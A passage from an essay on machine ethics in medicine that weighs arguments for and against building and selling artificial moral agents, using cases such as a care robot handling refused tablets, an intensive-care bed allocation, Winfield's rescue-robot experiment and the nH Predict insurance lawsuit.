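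The argument from understanding is more modest. The computer scientist James Gips hoped in 1994 that people who tried to program ethics would learn to behave more ethically. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, which depends on emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation. Formosa and Ryan reply that people can learn from both psychology and programming, and cite the rule that the Andersons' program MedEthEx extracted from ethicists' judgements. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) accept that the work might teach people something, but suggest that they could perhaps learn it in other ways. They add that someone can know what is right and still fail to do it. Even if Gips was right, his argument supports only research, since the Andersons got their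 rule without letting a machine make decisions about anyone.

### Does it follow that nobody should sell them?

If all seven reasons failed, nobody would have shown that AMAs are worth having. But governments usually let companies sell things that nobody has shown to be worth having. To conclude that companies should not sell AMAs, one also needs either evidence that AMAs do harm or an argument that they are the sort of product a company may sell only after proving its worth.

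Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention two harms. Calling a machine "moral" invites users to think that it cares about them, and a company may profit from the mistake. They also suggest that people who hand moral decisions to machines could lose some of their own moral skill. But they present this loss as a possibility, and their first objection is mainly to advertising. Their moratorium also covers an odd set of machines, because it applies to robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". Read literally, it would allow a company to sell EthEl as a medication reminder that still made all the same moral decisions, but not to sell an ordinary infusion pump as a "pump with ethical reasoning".

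Opponents of the moratorium argue for the opposite presumption, that companies may sell AMAs unless someone shows good reason to stop them. A ban would interfere with engineers' freedom to choose their work and adults' freedom to buy what they like. If the danger is that buyers will misunderstand the product, there are milder remedies, such as honest labelling. Some people probably stake their happiness on naive self-help books, but that is hardly a reason to ban the books. The chance that an AMA might face a dilemma doesn't seem enough to justify a ban either, because the breath-test lock already faces one without any moral reasoning.

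This case is strongest when the machine makes decisions only about the person who bought it. An adult who buys a companion robot for himself can accept the risk of its decision about the fourth glass of wine. In the bed case, the hospital buys the program, and the lives of two patients who had no say in the purchase depend on its decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted their moratorium to protect the "indirect user" as well as the consumer. The hospital's freedom to buy what it likes is a poor justification to give the patient who doesn't get the bed.

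Medicine also differs from most markets in that a company must show that a new drug works and is acceptably safe before selling it. If AMAs that make decisions about patients are more like drugs than like ordinary consumer products, then van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the premise they need, at least in medicine, which is that the builder bears the burden of proof. The builder would still bear it even if some of the seven reasons were good, because a good reason to want AMAs in general is not evidence that a particular one works.

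### Research, building, selling and use

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists answer the critique separately and hold a range of views on each reason. All eight think the scientific study of AMAs has considerable value, but they do not jointly defend selling them. Alan Winfield wants to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and is sceptical about using AMAs in the real world. Ben Byford thinks the field is not yet ready to make firm recommendations to industry. The Andersons recommend keeping people in charge where the ethics is disputed.

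Adam Poulsen wants AMAs in health care, but only with limited freedom, in kinds of situations specified beforehand. He wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, for instance by detecting that a lonely patient needs company. He would not give surgical robots the same freedom, because an ethical decision during an operation could injure the patient.

Most of this is compatible with a pause on sales. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted the pause partly so that academics could study the issues. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what someone plans to do. A philosopher who codes old cases to see what rule fits them needs little justification beyond curiosity and a modest budget, while a team that builds a working machine has to justify a larger expense. Formosa and Ryan point out that research doesn't normally have to be the best possible use of its money, and that a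 single AMA in a laboratory won't erode anyone's moral skills.

Selling a machine is different because the company loses control over how people use it. A care home might use a machine designed for lucid patients on confused ones. The company also has to please whoever pays. A chain of care homes might prefer a machine that seldom calls the nurse, because nurses are expensive, and might describe the infrequent calls as respect for patients' autonomy.

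A hospital that uses an AMA on patients has the most to justify. Formosa and Ryan say that society can pay for both AMAs and health care, but a ward with a fixed budget may have to choose between a machine and a nurse. They conclude overall that people should develop AMAs responsibly and use them in certain contexts, largely by showing that no objection rules out every AMA. That is a good answer to someone who wants to ban all AMAs, but a hospital also needs a reason to use a particular AMA on its own patients.

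### Can a machine act at all?

Sison and Redín think the critics are right to reject AMAs, but for deeper reasons than the critics gave. For Aristotle, an action is voluntary if it originates in an agent who wants something and knows what she is doing. Moral praise and blame are for voluntary actions, and depend on what the agent did, why and in what circumstances. Suppose two nurses each leave the old man alone after he refuses his tablet, one because she respects his decision and the other because her shift is about to end. Both treat him the same way, but only the first has acted well. A home-care machine that leaves him alone has neither motive, because it doesn't want anything and its designers chose its goal.

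Sison and Redín therefore place machines under what Aristotle called production (*poiesis*), which is judged by skill in making or doing something, rather than action (*praxis*), which is judged by virtue. In their view, a program that follows ethical rules is no more ethical than one that follows mechanical rules. They also hold that an agent who is unable to do wrong is not free and so does not act voluntarily. In the joint reply, however, the Andersons say they do not want their machines to be able to do wrong, and they would blame the designers and builders for any failure.

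The AMAs that Formosa and Ryan defend need no will or consciousness, so showing that machines lack them does not show that a hospital should never let a machine decide when to call a nurse. For that, Sison and Redín need a premise about responsibility, which they supply by asking what there is to gain by delegating moral decisions to machines, however quick or efficient, if they can't take responsibility. One answer is that patients might get better decisions. But a nurse who wrongly pressures the old man can explain herself, apologise and lose her job, and a patient may reasonably care about that too.

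In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) hold that only humans are moral agents, and they oppose fully automated systems in medicine. They analyse human responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) concludes that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool incapable of ethical judgement.

How much this rules out depends on what accountability requires. If a clinician must personally make every moral decision about a patient, then no AMA is acceptable in medicine. But it might be enough for particular people to set the machine's limits in advance and answer for the results. Formosa and Ryan lean towards this view, and compare these people to a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. On this view, a narrow machine like EthEl could be acceptable, provided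 it met the standards medicine applies to other new treatments.

### What medicine asks of a new treatment

Doctors generally expect a new treatment to do more good than the existing alternative, with risks in proportion to the benefit. They also expect patients to consent to it and someone to monitor it for problems once it is in use. These expectations make sense for a machine that makes moral decisions, though some are much harder to apply to a machine than to a drug.

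The alternative to a home-care AMA might be a nurse or a simple device that calls the nurse after every refusal. The builder would find it harder to justify the AMA against the device. If the device prevents as many dangerous omissions and makes only a few more calls, the AMA's moral reasoning adds little but expense. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that robots appear to gain no critical or unique function from ethical reasoning, and this comparison would test that claim for a particular machine. The AMA would be easier to justify where there was no nurse to call, so Poulsen's appeal to the global shortage of carers has some force.

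A trial would also need a definition of "better". Suppose patients with the AMA feel less harassed than patients with a nurse, but two more in every thousand end up in hospital. Whether this is an improvement is a moral question, and researchers couldn't answer it by enrolling more patients. Drug trials can raise similar questions, for example when a drug extends life but makes it less pleasant. But the AMA's purpose is to decide the trade-off between health and the patient's wishes. Before the trial, the hospital would have to decide, ideally with its patients, how much extra illness it would accept in order to leave people alone. It might then be able to write the answer down as a fixed rule and do without the AMA.

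The size of the risk depends on the decision. If the home-care machine calls the nurse unnecessarily, she loses half an hour. A mistake about who gets the intensive-care bed may kill a patient. Doctors usually justify the risks of a treatment by its benefits to the same patient, but in the bed case one patient bears the risk and the other gets the benefit, whether a doctor or a machine chooses. A doctor's bad judgement mostly affects her own patients, whereas a company may sell the same program to hundreds of hospitals. If METHAD's designers had sold it with its early bias towards treating patients who refuse blood transfusions, every buyer would have received the same bad advice.

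Consent is fairly straightforward in the refusal case. The old man can agree to have the machine if someone first tells him when it will accept a refusal and when it will call the nurse. He needs to know more about it than he would about a drug. Patients can consent to blood-pressure tablets without knowing how they work, but a patient who lets a machine decide how far to respect his wishes has good reason to ask how much weight it gives them. *Why care resists coding* (2026) adds that medical AI does not by itself secure the transparency and accountability that support shared decisions, so its designers, users and regulators have to make sure it doesn't undermine them.

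In the bed case, consent hardly works. Both patients may be too ill to give it, and if one agrees to let the program decide while the other refuses, the hospital can't do what both want.

Monitoring may be the hardest demand to meet. Once a drug is on sale, doctors report suspected side effects, many of which, such as rashes and seizures, are easy to see. A bad moral decision may leave no visible injury. If the machine nags the old man until he gives in, his records will show that he takes his tablets, and the manufacturer may count him as a success. To find such cases, somebody would have to ask patients how the machine treats them and review a sample of its decisions, including ones where nothing seemed to go wrong. The reviewer would also need the authority to switch the machine off.

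## Are such machines inevitable?

A hospital might see little point in asking for good reasons to build AMAs if they were coming whatever anyone decided. Several machine ethicists have called them inevitable, but the word covers four different claims:

1. Machines will work in hospitals and in patients' homes.
2. People will give some of those machines moral roles.
3. A machine with a moral role will need to reason morally.
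4. People should therefore build machines that reason morally.

The list begins with predictions and ends with advice, and it is possible to accept any of the claims and reject the next.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote writers who defend different parts of the argument for inevitability. Anderson and Anderson begin with machines being present among people and the harm they could do. Wendell Wallach expects moral reasoning to become "a technological necessity" in robots. Writing with Colin Allen, he calls AMAs "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", which is a more cautious claim than it first appears.

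Matthias Scheutz goes further than any of them, arguing that any everyday decision can become a moral one if each option might harm somebody. On his view, a machine that acts among people needs moral competence even if nobody has given it a moral role.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that this would cover far too many machines. Factory robots sometimes injure and even kill workers, so they would have to become AMAs. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, so would an internet-connected fridge or kettle. The kettle is a slightly unfair example, because Scheutz is writing about machines that choose between actions, which a kettle doesn't do. The factory robot is a better example because it may have to choose when to move its arm, and a guard rail or a sensor will protect the workers without any moral reasoning.

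The parties to this dispute agree that machines are entering health care but disagree about what follows from that. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite industry figures showing that sales of professional service robots rose by 25% in 2015, to 41,060 units, and sales of medical robots by 7%. More recently, *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, 2026) lists diagnosis, clinical notes, appointments and patient triage among the tasks that AI agents already support. Stroud and Sharp use "AI agent" to mean a generative system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight.

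### The dilemma over moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put their objection as a dilemma. Either people will give the machines in hospitals moral roles or they won't.

If the machines entering hospitals won't have to reason about ethics, the prediction that they are inevitable is true but uninteresting. Hospitals have long contained microwaves and coffee machines, and nobody expects those to reason about ethics. The same is true of a therapy dog, even though it acts on its own, because its handlers only have to train it to be safe.

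If the argument is instead that people will give machines moral roles, machine ethicists have to show that this too is inevitable, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins think they can't. Their counterexample is Corti, the emergency-call software. A caller's life may depend on it, yet the operator still makes the decision and keeps the responsibility. They see no reason why the operator's role must eventually pass to the software.

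Corti shows that a machine can be useful in a life-and-death setting without a moral role, but not that people will always refrain from giving it one. Suppose an ambulance service connected Corti to its dispatch system, so that when two people called, the only free ambulance went to the one with the higher risk score. The software would be unchanged, but its score would now determine who got help first. Nobody would try this with the therapy dog, because a dog doesn't produce anything that looks like an answer to the question of whom to help first.

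So the dilemma defeats the claim that machines *must* receive moral roles, and leaves open the weaker prediction that some of them *will*.

### When there is nobody to ask

Formosa and Ryan open their article by saying it "seems inevitable" that people will have to give machines moral skills. They agree with the critics that toasters need only be safe, but they think some machines will have to make moral decisions because there won't be time to consult a person. Their main example is a driverless car that is about to crash and must choose where to steer.

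Few moral decisions in medicine are that fast. In the refusal case, a missed tablet usually takes hours to do harm, so EthEl has time to call a doctor. The doctors in the withdrawal case may have days. Even in the bed case, both patients have staff around them, and somebody has to wheel one of the patients to the bed.

Some medical devices do have to act within seconds. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock before anyone could ring a cardiologist. It also raises a moral question, since a dying patient may not want the shocks. But the patient and doctor can take their time over that question weeks in advance and have the shocks switched off.

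In medicine, staff shortages are more common than decisions that must be made within seconds. One nurse may be looking after forty residents at night, or a patient may live hours from the nearest clinic. Formosa and Ryan's wording covers such cases. They would consider an AMA where referring the decision to a person is impossible, "too inefficient, too slow", or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

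The claim that human decisions are "too inefficient" applies to far more of medicine than the claim that they are "impossible", but it is a weaker reason to build these machines. A car crash happens too fast for a person to decide what to do, and nobody can change that, whereas a care home can hire a second nurse. If the home has cut its night staff to save money, it has created its own need for the machine. Formosa and Ryan don't say how much expense or delay would justify taking a moral decision away from a person, and they would have to in order to use inefficiency as a reason.

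### An insurer's algorithm

A lawsuit in Minnesota may show what can happen when efficiency is the motive. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died. His estate and other families are suing the company over a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

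That estimate is a forecast, much like Corti's. But in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the company used it in place of doctors' judgement. They say that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from it. If that target applied to a single stay forecast at 20 days, staff could extend the stay by less than five hours to account for anything the program had missed about the patient.

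The company denies that the program makes decisions about coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe two groups of staff at naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the program. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. Only the roughly 122 physicians can refuse it, and the company says they judge each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the forecasts to plan for patients going home and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies.

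Even on this account, the program may affect patients, because a shorter forecast could lead a coordinator to ask sooner whether someone should leave. But the program would not be answering that question.

No court has decided which account is right. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2025 but let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The legal question is therefore close to the one van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask about Corti, which is whether a person still decides. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge left that question for later but ordered the company to hand over documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions.

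#### The figure of 90%

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" because they believe over 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal or go before an administrative judge. In *AI Health Enthusiasts Often Dream of Electric Sheep*, the bioethicist Thornburg presents this allegation as a finding, writing that the program "was found to have" that rate.

This doesn't measure how often the program is wrong, because patients probably appeal when they have a strong case. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of a different insurance market. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter piece critical of the insurers, gives figures for private Medicare plans as a whole in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of refusals to authorise treatment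 in advance, and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 refusals, that makes 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. We don't know how many of the other 880 refusals were wrong. Reversing nearly one refusal in ten is bad, but it is well below 90%, and most of these refusals had nothing to do with nH Predict.

A second piece of evidence comes from a Senate report that the magistrate judge cited. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and its software at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

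#### What the case would mean for inevitability

If the plaintiffs are right, an insurer gave a moral role to a machine that had no moral reasoning at all. (The company could reply that its staff were only applying Medicare's rules. But those rules ask whether a patient can get the necessary care elsewhere "as a practical matter", and it takes some judgement to say what is practical for a frail man of 91.)

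This would support the prediction that people will hand moral roles to machines, but it would count against the claim that machines need moral reasoning to receive them, since a forecast and a strict target would have been enough. Wallach or Scheutz could answer that a machine needs moral reasoning to fill such a role *well*. That may be true, but it isn't clear that moral reasoning would have helped Lokken, because an insurer that wanted shorter stays could have bought an AMA and told it to give great weight to saving money. Letting the staff overrule the forecast would have been simpler than giving the machine moral reasoning.

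Humana also faces a class action over the same program. Cigna's customers allege that its doctors used an automated tool to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that they have asked a court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. If the allegation is true, the doctors made these decisions in name only, since nobody can consider a claim in a second. Keeping a person in the process prevents a machine from taking over a moral role only if that person has time to disagree with the machine.

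### Language models and the pressure to delegate

Hospitals could also hand moral roles to machines gradually, as staff get used to asking language models for help. Stroud and Sharp expect that pressure to cut costs will reach the work of clinical ethicists. They describe a system under development that applies several ethical frameworks to a case, and suggest that an ethicist might one day use something like it for a second opinion. They also think it could help clinicians in places with no ethics service. The system would be a moral adviser in both settings, but it would probably have more influence in the second, where nobody trained in ethics would be there to question it.

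Their article is a forecast, and they don't count how many clinicians or patients already take moral questions to a chatbot. They also observe that bioethicists have been more sceptical of AI agents than other health professionals. So they give good reason to expect pressure to delegate, but much weaker reason to expect everyone to give in to it.

In the preprint *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) examine networks of AI agents that work together on longer tasks. Developers have designed some to ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent to a test or treatment. This is closer to a moral role than writing notes or booking appointments, because obtaining consent requires judging whether a patient has understood enough to agree. Ranisch and Salloch expect such systems to spread quickly, but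 report that researchers have tested only a few in health care so far. They also think full independence from professionals will be inappropriate in many settings.

### If they are coming anyway

Even if AMAs are inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should build them. Some patients will always catch infections in hospital, and nobody takes that as a reason to spread them. Formosa and Ryan accept that inevitability is not a reason in favour of something. They suggest that machine ethicists really mean that, since AMAs are inevitable, people should not *oppose* them. But that argument works only if opposition would change nothing. Hospitals can't eliminate infections, but their efforts make infections rarer. Similarly, opponents of AMAs might keep them out of intensive care even if they can't keep them out of living rooms.

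A better argument is that if careless companies are going to build AMAs, careful ones should build them first, so that hospitals have something better to buy. Formosa and Ryan make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any cognitive task people can. They say that if people are going to develop it, it may be prudent to create AMAs first, to learn how to build ethical limits into more powerful machines. They mention this only briefly, and a machine that reminds people to take their tablets is much less dangerous than artificial general intelligence.

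In medicine, the argument from competition depends on whether the careful machine would replace the careless one. It might if the buyer wanted what was best for patients. A good early AMA could also give regulators a standard for refusing to approve anything worse. But a buyer who mainly wants to save money has no reason to choose the careful machine. The plaintiffs in Minnesota allege that the creator of nH Predict intended it to save insurers money, and a more careful rival would not have met that demand. The company selling the careful machine might even make matters worse by showing that hospitals will let machines make moral decisions, because other companies could then sell hospitals cheaper machines. It could avoid that risk by building a good moral adviser instead, or a simple device that calls the nurse.

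The argument also assumes that the careless companies can't be stopped. Medical regulators can keep a product off the market, and AI developers have sometimes voluntarily withheld their own. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it, for example to write fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November.

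That decision concerned a general-purpose model rather than an AMA for hospitals, and it delayed the release without preventing it. OpenAI's competitors were also free to carry on. Still, the delay shows that a developer can choose when to release a model it has already built. A hospital considering whether to let a machine respond when patients refuse tablets has an easier choice, because it can leave that to its nurses.

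## Can they prevent harm that safe machines cannot?

A hospital would have a good reason to let a machine make a moral decision if this prevented harm that nurses and simpler devices could not prevent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Matthias Scheutz's claim that "the only way to minimize human harm is to build morally competent robots".

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines without making them moral agents. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades, and a lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people. Where a machine stays dangerous, people restrict its use, for example by keeping chainsaws out of children's nurseries. Hospitals do the same when they cap the dose on an infusion pump or keep visitors out of the X-ray room.

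They also object to the word "moral". If the aim is only to stop machines hurting people, they would call the result a safe robot. They borrow another critic's phrase and call "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse" that brings in ideas about care and feeling. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Erica Neely points out that utilitarian and Kantian ethics don't require a moral agent to feel anything. That is true, but an old man who hears that his home-care machine is "moral" is unlikely to have those theories in mind, a problem that honest labelling would solve.

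Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the joint reply, gives a better reason to think that safety and morality differ. He imagines a gravely ill patient with sound judgement who decides to stop eating. A robot keeps feeding her without injuring her. The robot is safe, but many people would say it is wronging her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that ethics is more than safety, so they can't object to Fossa's verdict. They could still say that the designers should make the robot stop when the patient tells it to, which doesn't require the robot to reason about why it should stop.

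### Where safety might run out

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe machines and moral ones a false dichotomy, and describe three situations where they think safety is not enough. Each has a medical version, but some support AMAs much more strongly than others.

One such harm comes from inaction. Proponents say a safe robot does no harm itself but won't rescue someone from a river. Suppose the home-care machine finds the old man lying on his kitchen floor. If its designers had thought only about what it might do to him, it could steer round him and carry on. But a fall detector calls for help without any moral reasoning, and so could this machine. Moral reasoning would matter if the old man were unhurt but embarrassed and told the machine not to call anyone.

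His safety would then conflict with his wishes, as it does when he refuses his tablet. In such cases, Formosa and Ryan would prefer a machine like EthEl to one built only for safety. Alejandro Rosas argues in the joint reply that a care robot can respond ethically without representing any moral principle. Its designers can work out what it should do in each kind of situation and give it rules to follow. For example, it might have a rule to record a lucid patient's refusal and leave him alone. Rosas thinks this is always possible in a limited domain, except perhaps if the robot has to make a patient feel cared for.

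Adam Poulsen would put both kinds of design in one machine. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer and choose the speed but always puts safety first, taking back control if she is about to hit something. That priority is sensible for collisions but would be a mistake with medication, because a machine that always put health first would never let a patient refuse a tablet when refusing was risky.

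The remaining situation is a conflict between the safety of two people, as in the bed case. A machine can't avoid the risk by calling a nurse or respecting a refusal, because either choice may kill someone. Formosa and Ryan mention a robotic triage nurse that has to ration medicines. This is their strongest example, and a team of roboticists has tested a very simple version of the problem.

### Winfield's rescue robot

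Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot to prevent harm that its inaction would allow (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 cm, with a virtual square "hole" 60 cm across. Robot A could detect the hole and had to get past it to reach a goal. Robot H, which stood in for a human, couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

A chose its moves with a "consequence engine", a simulation that ran twice a second. Each run tested about 30 possible moves and predicted what would happen to each robot over the next ten seconds. To explain the method, Winfield and colleagues score outcomes from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If A stands still, it scores 0 for itself, but the human falls in and scores 10. If A drives into her path, they may bump into each other, which scores 4 for both. Under their rule, A picks the move that is least dangerous for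 the human, and considers its own safety only if its choice makes no difference to her, so here it drives into her path.

In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, it also intercepted H every time. The team then added another robot, H2, so that two "humans" were the same distance from the hole, but gave A no rule for choosing between them. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explains that such a rule should come from ethicists rather than engineers, and that the team wanted to see what A would do in a balanced dilemma.

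A saved one robot in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. It had time to save one, but in the failed runs it "dithered", in Winfield's word. It set off towards one robot, then turned round when it detected the danger to the other, and ran out of time to save either. The successes were partly luck. The robots never started from exactly the same place at exactly the same moment, so sometimes A detected one robot's danger first and saved it before turning to the other.

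Formosa and Ryan quote critics who said that making this robot more capable would solve the problem, but making it "more ethical" would not. A faster robot might have saved both. Formosa and Ryan reply that even the most capable machine will sometimes be unable to save everyone, and will then have to choose.

Neither remedy fits the 14 failures very well. A could probably have saved one robot in most of them if it had finished one rescue before starting another, though the team didn't test this. H and H2 were identical, so a coin toss would have been a good way to choose. Ethics would have mattered more if the two had differed, for example if one had stood for a child. The experiment shows that a machine can prevent harm by stepping in and that it can fail badly without a rule for conflicts, but not that the machine has to work out the rule for itself.

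It is also very different from a hospital ward. A relied on an external tracking system to locate the other robots, a laptop to run the simulation and a preprogrammed map. Winfield and colleagues did not claim that an ethicist would accept A as ethical. Winfield later told the engineering magazine Create Digital that his simple ethical robots were "kind of 'safety plus'". In the joint reply, however, he says that such descriptions miss the point, because an act is ethical if there is a good intention behind it, and the designers supply the intention. By that standard, the guard on a lawn mower is also ethical, because its designers intended it to protect people's feet.

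### One bed and two patients

The bed case is harder than Winfield's third trial because the patients differ. Suppose the doctors make these estimates (the numbers are an illustration):

| | Younger patient | Patient who arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of survival without it | 50% | 5% |
| Further years of life if they survive | 40 | 10 |

A rule against harming anyone, or letting anyone come to harm, gives a machine no guidance here because it forbids every option. If the younger patient gets the bed, the patient who arrived first will almost certainly die. Giving it to the patient who arrived first would lower the younger one's chances by 30 points, and leaving it empty would be worse than either.

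Telling the machine to do the least harm doesn't determine who should get the bed, because harm can be counted in lives or in years. If the younger patient gets the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. If the patient who arrived first gets it, the number is 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90, so counting lives narrowly favours that patient. But the bed would give that patient an average of 3.5 extra years (35% of 10) and the younger patient 12 (30% of 40), so counting years favours the younger one. The choice between lives and years can't be made by a guard or sensor, so Formosa and Ryan are right that somebody has to rank the patients on moral grounds.

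The critics' best reply is that a committee could make this decision months in advance. Its policy could be to give the bed to the patient whose chances it would improve most, unless the two improvements are within ten percentage points of each other, in which case the bed goes to whoever arrived first. Here the improvements are 35 and 30 points, so the patient who arrived first gets the bed. To apply this policy, a program only has to compare the improvements and the arrival times. Rosas takes a similar view of driverless cars in the joint reply. He thinks the law should settle what they do in unavoidable crashes, and that they should comply without any moral reasoning.

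This reply also covers choices that have to be made in real time, because the committee writes the policy beforehand and the program applies it when the choice arises. The committee can therefore consult patients and publish the policy, which it couldn't do with two people waiting for a decision.

The reply is weaker when a case falls outside the policy. Another hospital forty minutes away may have a free bed, and the younger patient could probably survive the journey. The patient who arrived first may have told a nurse last week that he never wanted intensive care again. Or a long-standing disability unrelated to the present illness may have lowered one patient's survival estimate. The program would carry on subtracting each time, because nobody gave it the relevant facts. The committee could add a rule for each case, but it would never think of them all. If the committee also gave the program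 reasons for the rules and a way to settle conflicts between them, the program would start to look like an explicit ethical agent.

Handling such a case requires noticing that the policy doesn't fit and working out what to do instead. A plain program can leave the second task to a doctor. In the joint reply, Ben Byford worries that a machine with only safety features will do nothing in a situation its code doesn't cover. This problem is manageable in intensive care, because nearby staff can take over.

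Noticing that a case is unusual is harder, and a program can't refer an unusual case to a doctor if it doesn't detect it. A language model that read both patients' notes might pick out the remark about never wanting intensive care again. But it could show the remark to the doctors and leave the decision to them, which would make it a moral adviser. An AMA would have a clear advantage only if the case were urgent, the policy didn't cover it and no clinician could be reached. That might happen in a remote clinic, but it should be rare in an intensive-care unit.

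### Complexity and envelopment

The argument from complexity is also based on unforeseen cases. According to this argument, engineers can't predict everything a complex robot will do, so they must give it some moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people can restrict where the robot works. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can't predict its next move, but this does no harm because it can only play Go.

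Even some defenders of machine ethics reject the argument from complexity. Winfield says in the joint reply that every robot is somewhat unpredictable among people because people are unpredictable, so complexity is no special reason to build AMAs. Rosas thinks the important thing is the range of facts a machine can learn and act on. Anderson and Anderson are more hopeful, and say that a learned ethical principle can guide everything their robots do, including in situations nobody anticipated. But their robots score actions on a fixed list of duties, so the principle will work in a new situation only if the list covers whatever matters there.

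Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turns restricted use into a method called *envelopment*, which means restricting a machine's inputs, functions and surroundings so that situations it cannot handle do not arise. Robbins takes the term from Luciano Floridi, whose example is the dishwasher. A humanoid robot at a kitchen sink might ruin a non-stick pan or wash a tablet computer. A dishwasher avoids most such problems without being intelligent because it is a closed box.

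Robbins says that to envelop a machine, people need to know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, but not how it gets from input to output. With Corti, the emergency-call software, they can list every possible outcome. It can correctly identify a heart attack, miss one, report one that isn't happening, or correctly find none. The worst outcome is a missed heart attack, which Robbins says leaves the caller no worse off than without the software. This is slightly too optimistic, since an operator who suspected a heart attack might drop the idea after Corti failed to confirm it. Still, the hospital or ambulance service knows what the risk is.

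Robbins contrasts Corti with an imaginary robot that looks at arriving patients, talks to them and decides their place in the queue. It might meet almost anything, and if it underestimated how ill someone was, that person could die. His criteria give different answers for other hospital tasks:

| Task | What goes in | What can come out | Can a hospital envelop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a mole | One photograph | "Malignant" or "not malignant" | Yes |
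| Fetching drugs in a locked store | A prescription code | A packet | Yes, if staff stay out |
| Chasing missed tablets | The doctor's estimates, the time, whether the patient took the dose | A reminder, a call or nothing | Mostly |
| Carrying meals down a corridor | Whatever is in the corridor | Moving or stopping | Partly, at low speed |
| Assigning a bed by a committee's policy | Survival estimates and arrival times | A patient's name | Yes |
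| Triage by conversation | Anything a patient says or shows | A place in the queue | No |

The bed program meets the criteria well. Its designers can describe every possible input and output, yet one of its ordinary outputs may lead to a death. Envelopment protects patients from unexpected machine behaviour, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between patients' interests. Robbins recognises this limit. He says that people must decide separately which functions a machine should have, and that a well-enveloped machine may still be bad at its job.

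A language model would make the home-care machine much harder to envelop, because the old man could say anything to it. Robbins allows unlimited inputs if every possible output is harmless, as AlphaGo's are. A hospital could partly meet this condition by letting the model choose only between waiting, reminding him and calling the nurse. Waiting isn't harmless if he has missed a vital drug, so the hospital would also need to set a time limit after which the machine always calls the nurse.

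Formosa and Ryan object that envelopment can lead to deaths. If driverless cars may run only in special zones, people elsewhere still face the risk from human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. Similarly, a patient who lives hours from a clinic gets no help from a machine that the hospital allows only in its drug storeroom. Robbins would rather do without a machine than use one that nobody can practically envelop. Who is right about a given machine depends on how much harm patients suffer without it.

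### Compared with what?

When staff argue over which of two patients should get a bed, the delay can harm both. Decisions can also be inconsistent, with one consultant giving the bed to a patient whom another would refuse. The argument from harm depends on how many patients suffer as a result and whether a machine would do better. Neither Formosa and Ryan nor van Wynsberghe and Robbins give figures for this.

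There is little evidence on whether moral machines prevent harm to patients. Winfield wrote in the joint reply of 2019 that no explicit ethical agents were in real-world use and that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Studies of moral machines have mostly measured other things. Winfield's robot was tested on rescuing other robots, and METHAD's designers measured its agreement with ethicists. Poulsen reports a study in which 102 participants found a care robot that adapts to its user's values acceptable and usable. None of these studies counted injuries or deaths among patients.

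A fair comparison would also include the new harms that artificial moral agents could cause. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield says he used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but is no longer sure, because unscrupulous people might tamper with a robot's ethics. They might also tamper with a committee's policy, but a change to a short published rule would be easier to notice.

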